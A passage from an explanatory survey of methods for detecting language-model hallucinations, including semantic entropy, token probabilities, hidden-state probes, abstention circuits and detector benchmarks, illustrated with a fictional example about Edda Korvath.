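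Li and Du also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has a setting that adjusts how much rare answers count. For example, if 18 of 20 answers agree and the other two are each different, the ordinary entropy of the groups is 0.39. Rényi entropy of order 2 gives 0.20 because it puts less weight on the two stray answers. Li and Du apply the formula to a matrix built from the groups rather than to simple counts. They report scores that are more stable and better at separating right from wrong answers, especially with few samples. Softer grouping cannot help with the solvarine claim because all 20 answers agree.

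### Questions with several right answers

High entropy doesn't always mean that the model lacks knowledge, because a question can have several right answers. If ten replies to "Name a river in France" give the Seine, Loire, Rhône, Garonne and Dordogne twice each, the entropy is 1.61. That is higher than for the question about Korvath's medal, yet every answer is right. A narrower question, such as which river runs through Paris, avoids the problem.

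Some researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data. Semantic entropy combines the two, so a detector that uses it should work best on questions with one correct answer. The 2024 tests mostly contained such questions.

### What repeated sampling costs

For a short question, semantic entropy needs about ten extra answers and comparisons between them. If all ten agree, grouping them takes 9 comparisons, or 18 entailment checks, because each comparison runs in both directions. If all ten differ, it takes 90 checks. A small entailment model can do these checks with little compute, so generating the answers usually takes more compute than comparing them, especially when the model reasons at length before each one.

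Long answers take much more computation to check. Six questions with three new answers each make 18 extra answers per claim, or 90 for the five claims about Korvath. A biography with 35 claims, the average that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's responses, would need 630. SelfCheckGPT can use the same 20 repeated biographies to check every claim, but those biographies won't all cover the same points.

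The discrete version of semantic entropy doesn't need token probabilities, but it still requires repeated sampling. Researchers have also trained classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal numbers, which could make the extra answers unnecessary.

### How much do current models vary?

The best current models vary very little from one attempt to the next on easy questions, and many of their remaining errors recur. Evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark that gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, six times each, without search or other tools. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. People working without tools answered 90.8% of a sample of the prompts correctly.

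The researchers used the six attempts to estimate how often at least one of four attempts would be right (pass@4) and how often all four would be (pass^4). Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right. Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six, 5 leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, while pass@4 is 100%.

The next table uses their results to show how often errors persist. The last column estimates how often a model that has failed once would also fail three more attempts. It is the third column divided by the second, rounded to the nearest 5%.

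| Model and reasoning effort | Fails one attempt | Fails all four | Failures that persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 5.1% | 2.1% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 6.6% | 4.7% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 4.4% | 3.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 31.3% | 16.4% | 50% |

With more reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra failed less than half as often on a single attempt, but the share of prompts it failed four times out of four didn't change. The extra reasoning mostly removed errors that the model made on only some attempts. This is good for users but leaves fewer errors that a consistency check can find. A check could still catch some of the persistent failures, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time, but these scores don't distinguish that case from one repeated error.

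The results don't show how often models repeat factual errors. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and more than half of those prompts include an image. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. A small share of the failures, including some of Claude Fable 5.2's, were refusals or answers cut off at the length limit.

Changing the question slightly exposed failures that repeating it did not. The prompts form 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a single prompt correctly four times out of four in 97.5% of cases, but all four prompts in a family correctly four times each in only 92.4%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 52.6% and 18.6%. The second figure is lower partly because it requires 16 correct answers instead of four. But among the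 top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer repeatedly to one version of a task it can otherwise do.

Most of the wrong answers also came without a hedge. An AI judge found doubt or alternative answers in 19% of the failed cases it examined, and a second judge found them in 13%. The first judge's figure was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers for hedging, so these figures can't show whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

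## Can an error be read from the model's internal states?

Repeated sampling estimates a model's uncertainty from its answers. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also read the numbers it computes while writing a single answer. Detectors can use these numbers to help find errors, but they often do much worse on questions unlike those in their training data.

### Token probabilities

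The simplest internal signal is the probability of each token in the answer. If a model writes "1934" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.3. A low probability suggests a guess, but the probability also falls when the answer is longer or could be worded in other ways.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, get around both problems by having the model check its own answer. They ask it whether the answer is correct, allow only "Yes" or "No", and compute:

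confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The check uses one extra token. For multiple-choice tasks, the check compares the probabilities of the permitted answers instead. Across seven tasks, five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters had average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810.

The scores were less reliable as probabilities. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, because confidence tended to be close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers and concentrates probability on whatever earns slightly more reward. Further training on correct examples cut the gap for Qwen3-4B from 16 points to 3 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The examples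 came from the same seven tasks as the test, so the improvements may be smaller on other tasks.

A misleading document can also make a wrong answer look certain. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models passages rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. Token-level uncertainty stayed low on questions that a model mostly got right unaided but mostly got wrong after reading the false passage. In one example, a passage stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election. Qwen2.5-7B then named him as president, and the first token of its answer had a raw score of 45.3. Without the passage, its answer began with "Joe", which had a raw score of 30.6.

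### Hidden states and probes

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer updates the list using information from other tokens (Preiß, 2025, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*). The model uses the final list to score possible next tokens. The lists in between are called hidden states, and in Llama-3.3-70B each one contains 8,192 numbers.

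A linear probe is a small program that predicts something from a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

probability of error = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.2, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, which σ would convert to an error probability of about 60%.

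Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. Save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of each answer.
3. Label each answer right or wrong.
4. Find the weights that best predict the labels, then test them on answers left out of the training.

The language model itself doesn't change, and running the probe costs almost nothing.

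More complicated probes may not be much better than simple ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared a simple linear probe with twelve alternatives on three models of about 7 billion parameters. The simple probe had an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the others clearly beat it. Nearly all the signal lay along one direction, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers in the model's internal state, and removing it reduced detection to chance. These results come from controlled pairs of examples, so 0.952 is a poor guide to performance on ordinary answers. However, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss patterns a small neural network can learn.

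### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Labelling answers right or wrong requires an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid needing one by training probes to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute their semantic entropy and mark it as high or low. The probe learns to predict that mark from the hidden state of a single answer, so a new question needs no repeated sampling.

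*Semantic Entropy Probes* tested short answers from Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and sentence-length answers from Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. The questions came from four datasets, TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (reading comprehension without the passages), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (Google searches). For short answers, the probes separated high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. They also worked, slightly less well, on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

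Those AUROCs measure how well the probes predict entropy, not errors. At predicting errors, semantic entropy probes and ordinary probes did about equally well on datasets included in training. On a dataset left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world. Full semantic entropy, computed with ten extra answers, still detected errors better than the probes.

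A probe can also score well by learning a shortcut. On BioASQ, the probe for Llama 2 7B scored suspiciously well even in early layers. BioASQ was the only dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they leave little room for different answers. The probe could do well just by recognising these questions. The TriviaQA results were more reassuring. Adding a passage containing the answer to each question lowered the model's average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, though its training data included no such passages.

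Even a perfect entropy probe would not flag the false claim that Edda Korvath was the first to isolate solvarine, because the claim has an entropy of 0.

### Does the model recognise the name?

A model might invent facts about a person because it fails to detect that the name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of recognition in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

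They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. For each feature, they took the difference between how often it was active on known entities and how often it was active on unknown ones. Some features were active almost only on one group, across all four types of entity. For example, one feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented player Wilson Brown, while one for known entities was active on Michael Jordan and LeBron James.

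These features affect whether the model answers. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question in a set about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The features work partly through attention, the process that carries information from one token to another. When the "unknown" feature is strong, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name.

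To detect wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature from these recognition features. They found it in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, where it is also active on text such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." Its activation just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732.

Recognising a name is different from having learned a particular fact about the person. A feature that responded only to Korvath's name would give the same score to all five claims about her, including the true birthplace and the false medal date.

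### Catching invented names as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of a long answer as the model generates it. The probes target invented names, dates and citations rather than whole claims, because a name occupies specific tokens, while a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

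Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in the training answers as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Each entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last token of "born in 2002".

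The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The "adapted probe" is trained together with small additions to the language model, which improve detection but can change the model's answers.

| Test set | Average token probability | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
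| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics, not in training) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar on long answers, and adapted probes for three other models reached 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact.

The adapted probe detects 72% of invented entities on LongFact at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer and substitute "I don't know" when a score got too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, but about half of the correct answers were lost when hallucinations were meaningfully reduced. They consider the method still too unreliable for real products.

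The probes also worked on text that another model had written, with AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This makes them useful for checking models whose internal states are not public. Because the model reading the text has no access to the writing model's internal states, part of what the probe detects must be the reading model's own knowledge or something about how invented details are written, rather than the writing model's uncertainty.

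### When the right answer was already likely

If a probe can tell that a model's answer is wrong, the model may also have had the right answer available. Yeom and colleagues tested this by measuring how much probability a model puts on the right answer at the step where it starts to answer, which they call the commitment step. Commitment in this sense is unrelated to hedging, which seems to have its own internal direction.

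The right answer may have several wordings, so they add up the probabilities of every token that could begin one of them:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v), over all tokens v that can begin a wording of answer c

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives about half of its probability to "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), which can all start this answer. But the most probable single token is "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312, so a model that always picks the top token gets the question wrong.

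The study covered nine instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are), each tested on 3,000 trivia and search questions. An error counted as a "commitment failure" if the right answer had a P_mass of at least 0.2. Commitment failures made up between 16% and 47% of errors, and the share rose with model size. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors that were commitment failures | Errors where the first token was also wrong |
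|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

Commitment failures make up a larger share of errors in larger models partly because they become more frequent, not just because total errors fall. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, commitment failures rose from 401 to 780, while total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

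The headline range probably overstates how often the models had the right answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token fitted the right answer and the model went wrong afterwards, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability on "Adam" is weak evidence for Adam Smith, because many names start that way. The last column of the table is a safer measure because it leaves these cases out. It shows no rise between the two larger Qwen models, although they come from different generations.

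Yeom and colleagues argue that models fail when probability is spread over several wordings of the right answer. In Qwen3.5 9B, they compared 128 failures of the stricter kind with 840 correct answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2. The most probable wording of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. But the wrong first token averaged 0.44 in the failures, which leaves at most 0.56 for all wordings of the right answer combined. Much of the gap must therefore come from the right answer being less likely overall in the failures.

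In the largest instruction-tuned models, almost all of the right answer's probability was on one wording. A wrong token was more probable, on average about 1.5 to 1.7 times as probable as all wordings of the right answer combined. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings before choosing an answer would not fix a typical failure of this kind.

Instruction tuning seems to affect a model's confidence in wrong tokens more than size alone does. In the stricter failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in models without instruction tuning. This training may make chatbots more decisive whether or not they are right.

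P_mass can't serve as a detector because computing it requires the right answer, but a probe can be used without it. On multiple-choice questions, probes that read the hidden state before the first token predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 in the instruction-tuned models.

### What decides between answering and abstaining?

When a question has no available answer, the model should abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) studies how models choose between abstaining and "committing", which means giving an answer. A hedged answer such as "possibly Jonas Wrede" would presumably still count as committing.

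They compare two scores just before the model writes its first token:

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin predicts an answer, and the prediction matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a needed document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.640 to 0.913, averaging 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

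To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with a general pressure to open every gate and then with a pressure to close them. The components whose gates resisted the pressure make up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that push towards answering tend to come in earlier layers, and the later ones that push towards abstaining often fail to overcome the preference for answering. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, still had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question after its late layers had pushed towards abstaining.

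Strengthening either group of components mostly reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. Removing the answering components unexpectedly made the models answer more often and distinguish less well between the two kinds of question, so these components evidently do more than push towards an answer.

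Reading the circuit worked better than amplifying it. A small network trained on the components' separate contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.864 and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. On two new datasets, accuracy rose less, by an average of 6.9 points. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong year for Korvath's medal.

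### Moving a probe to new questions

Probes often lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar material. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on "hallucination neurons", small sets of units whose activity predicts false answers. Across six subject areas, the average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same area and 0.563 when they didn't, which is barely better than chance. Preiß tried 130 probe designs and found that the best ones didn't carry over to other benchmarks either.

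Some detectors transfer better to new datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained a similar detector on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B, and it reached 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on Google searches. This may be partly because all three sets consist of factual questions. The form of the answer also matters. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

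A probe trained on one dataset may work poorly on another, even when both include the same type of task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one collection of document-based answers and tested them on another. AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, although the training data included summaries.

Probes can fail on statements containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements, then tested them on negated versions. In some early layers, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes rated nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than the true ones. They had probably learned which words go together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well.

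### Is there a general signal of truth?

Researchers disagree about why these probes fail. Some think that models represent truth along a general direction and that the probes fail because their training data are too narrow. Others think that models have several separate signals, each tied to a kind of task, so no single probe will work on all tasks.

Evidence for separate signals comes from geometry as well as from failed transfers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for correct answers on each of three benchmarks. In two small models, the directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that they have little in common.

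In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's internal states contain both general and specialised truth directions. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or was told to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so one direction could fit every case even though training on one kind of statement hadn't found it.

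They also found that ordinary angles between probes poorly predict whether one probe can replace another. Most of the 8,192 numbers in a hidden state hardly vary in their data, so two probes can have very different weights and still make the same predictions. Similarity based on ordinary angles explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a measure that gives more weight to directions that vary explained 98%. The near-right angles that Armstrong and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence for separate signals.

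The joint probe's results are inconclusive because it was trained on every kind of data in the test. A stricter test would leave one kind out of training. It's also unclear whether the model uses the general direction. Pushing hidden states along a specialised direction made the model favour right answers more, but pushing along the general one made it favour them slightly less.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether a claim is true. Most simple true statements in these experiments are probably ones the model learned in training, so a probe for truth and a probe for familiarity would give nearly the same results. They would differ on falsehoods the model has learned as facts, like the solvarine claim. If nothing in the network connects solvarine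 with Pavel Orsk, even a better probe could not extract the correct answer.

When a model's internal states contain useful information about an error, broadening the probe's training data looks more promising than making the probe more complex. Probes that had failed on dishonest answers worked after joint training, and training on long answers improved detection in long answers, whereas Lee and colleagues gained little from more complex probes. To show that a probe detects truth, researchers would need to test it on true and false claims that the model repeats equally firmly, about subjects absent from the probe's training data.

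## Which errors do detectors miss?

A detector can find only errors that produce a signal it measures, such as disagreement between repeated answers or a low probability assigned to the tokens the model wrote. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) groups errors by the combination of answer consistency and token probability rather than by what the answer gets wrong.

| Type of error | Repeated answers | Token probability | Detectors that should notice |
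|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Differ | High | Consistency checks, judges |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Judges only |
| Confabulation | Differ | Low | Consistency checks, token probabilities, judges |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Token probabilities, judges |

A judge here is a language model that rates the answer using what it learned in training, so it can catch an entrenched error only if it hasn't learned the same falsehood. Chauhan uses "confabulation" much as Farquhar and colleagues do, for wrong answers that vary.

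The false claim that Edda Korvath was the first to isolate solvarine appears in all 20 repeated answers, so it is entrenched if its tokens are also probable. The medal date is harder to classify because the result depends on how token probabilities are summarized. Suppose the model writes the sentence in nine tokens, giving the year a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.99. The error would count as a confabulation in Chauhan's sense if judged by the lowest token probability, 0.3, but could count as drift if judged by the geometric mean, about 0.87.

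Knotted errors, in which a model repeats a wrong answer that looks improbable, can occur when the model splits its probability between several wordings of that answer. At temperature 1, it should rarely repeat any one improbable wording, but the wordings can be likely in total. For example, it might choose between "Korvath", "Edda Korvath" and "Dr Korvath" with a probability of about 0.3 each, so that about nine answers in ten name the same person.

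Chauhan tested 15 detectors on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 questions from each of four sets. The results partly supported the scheme. On questions about obscure people and things, the confabulation cell held the largest share of every model's answers (38% to 50%), but about 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers fell in the entrenched cell. For example, when repeatedly asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes answers "politician" every time.

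Combining detectors often helped. For Llama 3 on trivia questions, a weighted average of the top three reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.888 for the best judge alone.

Stronger models' errors on trivia were harder to detect. The best detector of each kind scored 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 but only 0.63 to 0.68 for the other two models. Chauhan suggests that more of the stronger models' errors are entrenched. Crude grading may also contribute, because the grading program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer almost word for word. It counted correct answers with different wording as errors, and these make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a model makes few real ones.

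### Questions that nobody can answer

One of the four sets, SelfAware, supplied 500 questions with no known answer, and on these all three kinds of detector fell to about chance. The best AUROC was 0.587 for Llama 3 and 0.528 for each of the other models. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors scored below 0.5, and the AUROC of P(True), which uses the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true, fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. No combination of detectors scored above 0.61.

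Detectors that rely on outputs miss fabrications that a model confidently repeats, because the model's answers agree and its tokens are probable. Chauhan calls this a "universal blind spot" of such detectors. A judge can't help much either, because it doesn't have the correct answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the test is weaker evidence for it than the scores suggest. Since no answer to these questions could match a reference, the grading program counted an answer as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". Only 7% to 12% of answers did. It counted the rest as confident fabrications, which could easily have included an answer explaining that historians disagree. The AUROC therefore measures how well a detector separates answers that contain stock phrases of doubt from all other answers, and only 36 to 60 answers per model contained such a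 phrase.

The evidence that the models repeated their fabrications is also weak. The entrenched cell contains 62% of Llama 3's answers and about 71% of those from each of the other models. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the measure of consistency was an exact match in wording. Every answer scored zero, and the threshold classified them all as "consistent". Only the Llama 3 figure, which comes from a check for contradictions, is informative about repetition. Another 27% of Llama 3's answers counted as drift.

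Llama 3's internal states contained a weak signal. A probe trained on trivia scored 0.63 on SelfAware when applied to layer 8, with a lower bound of 0.51 after correcting for the four layers tested. It scored 0.43 when applied to the last layer.

Chauhan recommends catching unanswerable questions before scoring any answers, then declining them or searching for evidence. This requires a detector for unanswerable questions. That may be an easier problem, judging by the results Nguyen and colleagues got from the margin between answering and abstaining.

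### Fourteen methods retested

Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without being given any documents. The researchers compared the methods' results across the three labels from their re-elicitation test: semantic illusions (sometimes answered correctly), expressed uncertainty (never correct, but sometimes hedged) and confabulations (never correct or hedged).

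The table gives averages for the seven uncertainty-based methods. "Invited" means the labels also accounted for an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know".

| Measure | Labels | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score | Not invited | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination score | Invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed | Not invited | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
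| Errors missed | Invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected | Not invited | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected | Invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Kim and colleagues don't consider expressed uncertainty to be hallucination. They conclude that these methods mostly detect such uncertainty, and that giving it a high score is a failure. They also stress that the methods missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation. Results varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points around the mean of 50.4%.

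### Did the detectors see any uncertainty?

The label "expressed uncertainty" requires only one hedged reply to a paraphrase of the prompt, even if the model's original answer was firm and false. The detectors saw only the original prompt, so flagging such an answer would be a success.

Inviting the models to admit doubt raised the share of errors labelled "expressed uncertainty" from 2% to 32%, so on most of the questions with this label, the models must have admitted doubt only when invited to. Their original answers to those questions were probably false and unhedged, unless the original prompt contained the same invitation, which seems unlikely.

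The detectors never saw the labels or the added instruction, so the jump from 34.2% to 50.4% doesn't mean that they got worse. Weighting each miss rate by the share of errors with that label gives the overall rate:

not invited: 0.36 × 34.2% + 0.62 × 35.6% + 0.02 × 22.9% ≈ 34.8%

invited: 0.04 × 50.4% + 0.64 × 35.9% + 0.32 × 30.8% ≈ 34.8%

The calculation is approximate because it combines averages over several methods, but the match suggests that only the labels changed. The invitation moved the easier cases out of the confabulation group and left the hardest ones in it.

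The data better fit the narrower conclusion that detectors have most trouble with errors the model won't express doubt about even when invited to, much as Chauhan's scheme predicts for entrenched errors. In this test, though, these make up only about 6% of all missed errors under the second set of labels, while semantic illusions make up about two thirds. To find out whether detectors catch errors more often in hedged answers, researchers would need to label the original replies as hedged or firm and compare detection rates.

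### Why some errors resist correction

The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but under 4% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't follow from the definitions, because the methods never saw the paraphrases used for labelling. Selection still explains part of it. A question counts as a confabulation only if the model fails it on every attempt, whereas the model has answered a semantic illusion correctly at least once. A method that only prompts the model for a new answer will therefore rarely fix a confabulation.

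Methods that supplied outside knowledge worked better, correcting about 20% of confabulations, but they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacked the fact the model needed.

In one comparison, methods using internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, and methods using verbal expressions of uncertainty were the worst at detecting confabulations. The comparison covered only four methods of the first kind and two of the second, and one method was in both groups.

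### What imperfect detection costs

A chatbot that withholds every answer a detector flags also withholds some right answers. Yona and colleagues estimate that cutting errors from 25% to 5% discards 52% of right answers, based on a simulation that didn't use a language model. They drew 25,000 artificial confidence scores, three quarters for right answers and one quarter for wrong ones. They used a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which leans high, for right answers and a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which leans low, for wrong ones. They chose these distributions to resemble published results from real models.

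With these curves, the shares of answers that score above a threshold t are:

right answers kept = 1 − t^1.8

wrong answers kept = (1 − t)^1.3

To cut errors from 25 to 5 per 100 questions, a detector can let through only a fifth of the wrong answers. The share it lets through at threshold t is (1 − t)^1.3, which equals 0.2 when t is about 0.71. At that threshold it keeps 1 − 0.71^1.8, or about 46%, of the right answers and rejects the other 54%, close to the simulated figure of 52%.

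The next table converts the reported losses into results for 100 questions.

| Detector's AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |
| 0.95 | At least 71 | 5 | At most 24 | Under 7% |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. With an AUROC of 0.71, about one in eight of the answers a user receives is still wrong. Reducing that to one in twenty with the same curves would lose about 97% of the right answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves near a score of 1, so it is a poor forecast for any real system.

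AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a detector must discard to reduce errors. A detector that identifies half of all errors with certainty and ranks the other answers at random has an AUROC of 0.75. This detector can halve the errors without discarding any right answers, whereas the simulated detector would discard about 20% of them. But to reach the 5% target, the detector with partly random rankings would have to discard 60% of the right answers. Developers should therefore measure how many right answers they lose at the error rate they want.

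The software could check flagged answers against documents instead of discarding them. This would avoid much of the loss but require searching. At an AUROC of 0.71, the software would have to check 59 of every 100 answers.

### Labels based on word overlap

AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it, and many studies have labelled answers as right or wrong by counting the words they share with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Researchers combine the two into an F1 score and often label answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations.

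| Reference | Model's answer | F1 | Label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Edda Korvath won the Aldermark Medal in 1938 | 0.22 | Hallucination | Right |
| Edda Korvath won the Aldermark Medal in 1938 | Edda Korvath won the Aldermark Medal in 1934 | 0.88 | Correct | Wrong |

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels from ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge with the verdicts of three human annotators on 200 answers. The annotators agreed that an answer was wrong in only 40% of the cases that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations, compared with 74% for the GPT-4o-mini judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary answers.

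They then rescored six detectors with the judge's labels. The largest drop was for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Its AUROC for Mistral 7B on Google search questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is the difference divided by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%.

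Other results changed much less. Semantic entropy's average score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama 3.1 8B. Word-overlap labels therefore inflated some detectors' scores far more than others'. Farquhar and colleagues' main results for semantic entropy don't have this problem, because they used GPT-4 for grading.

### Answer length as a rival detector

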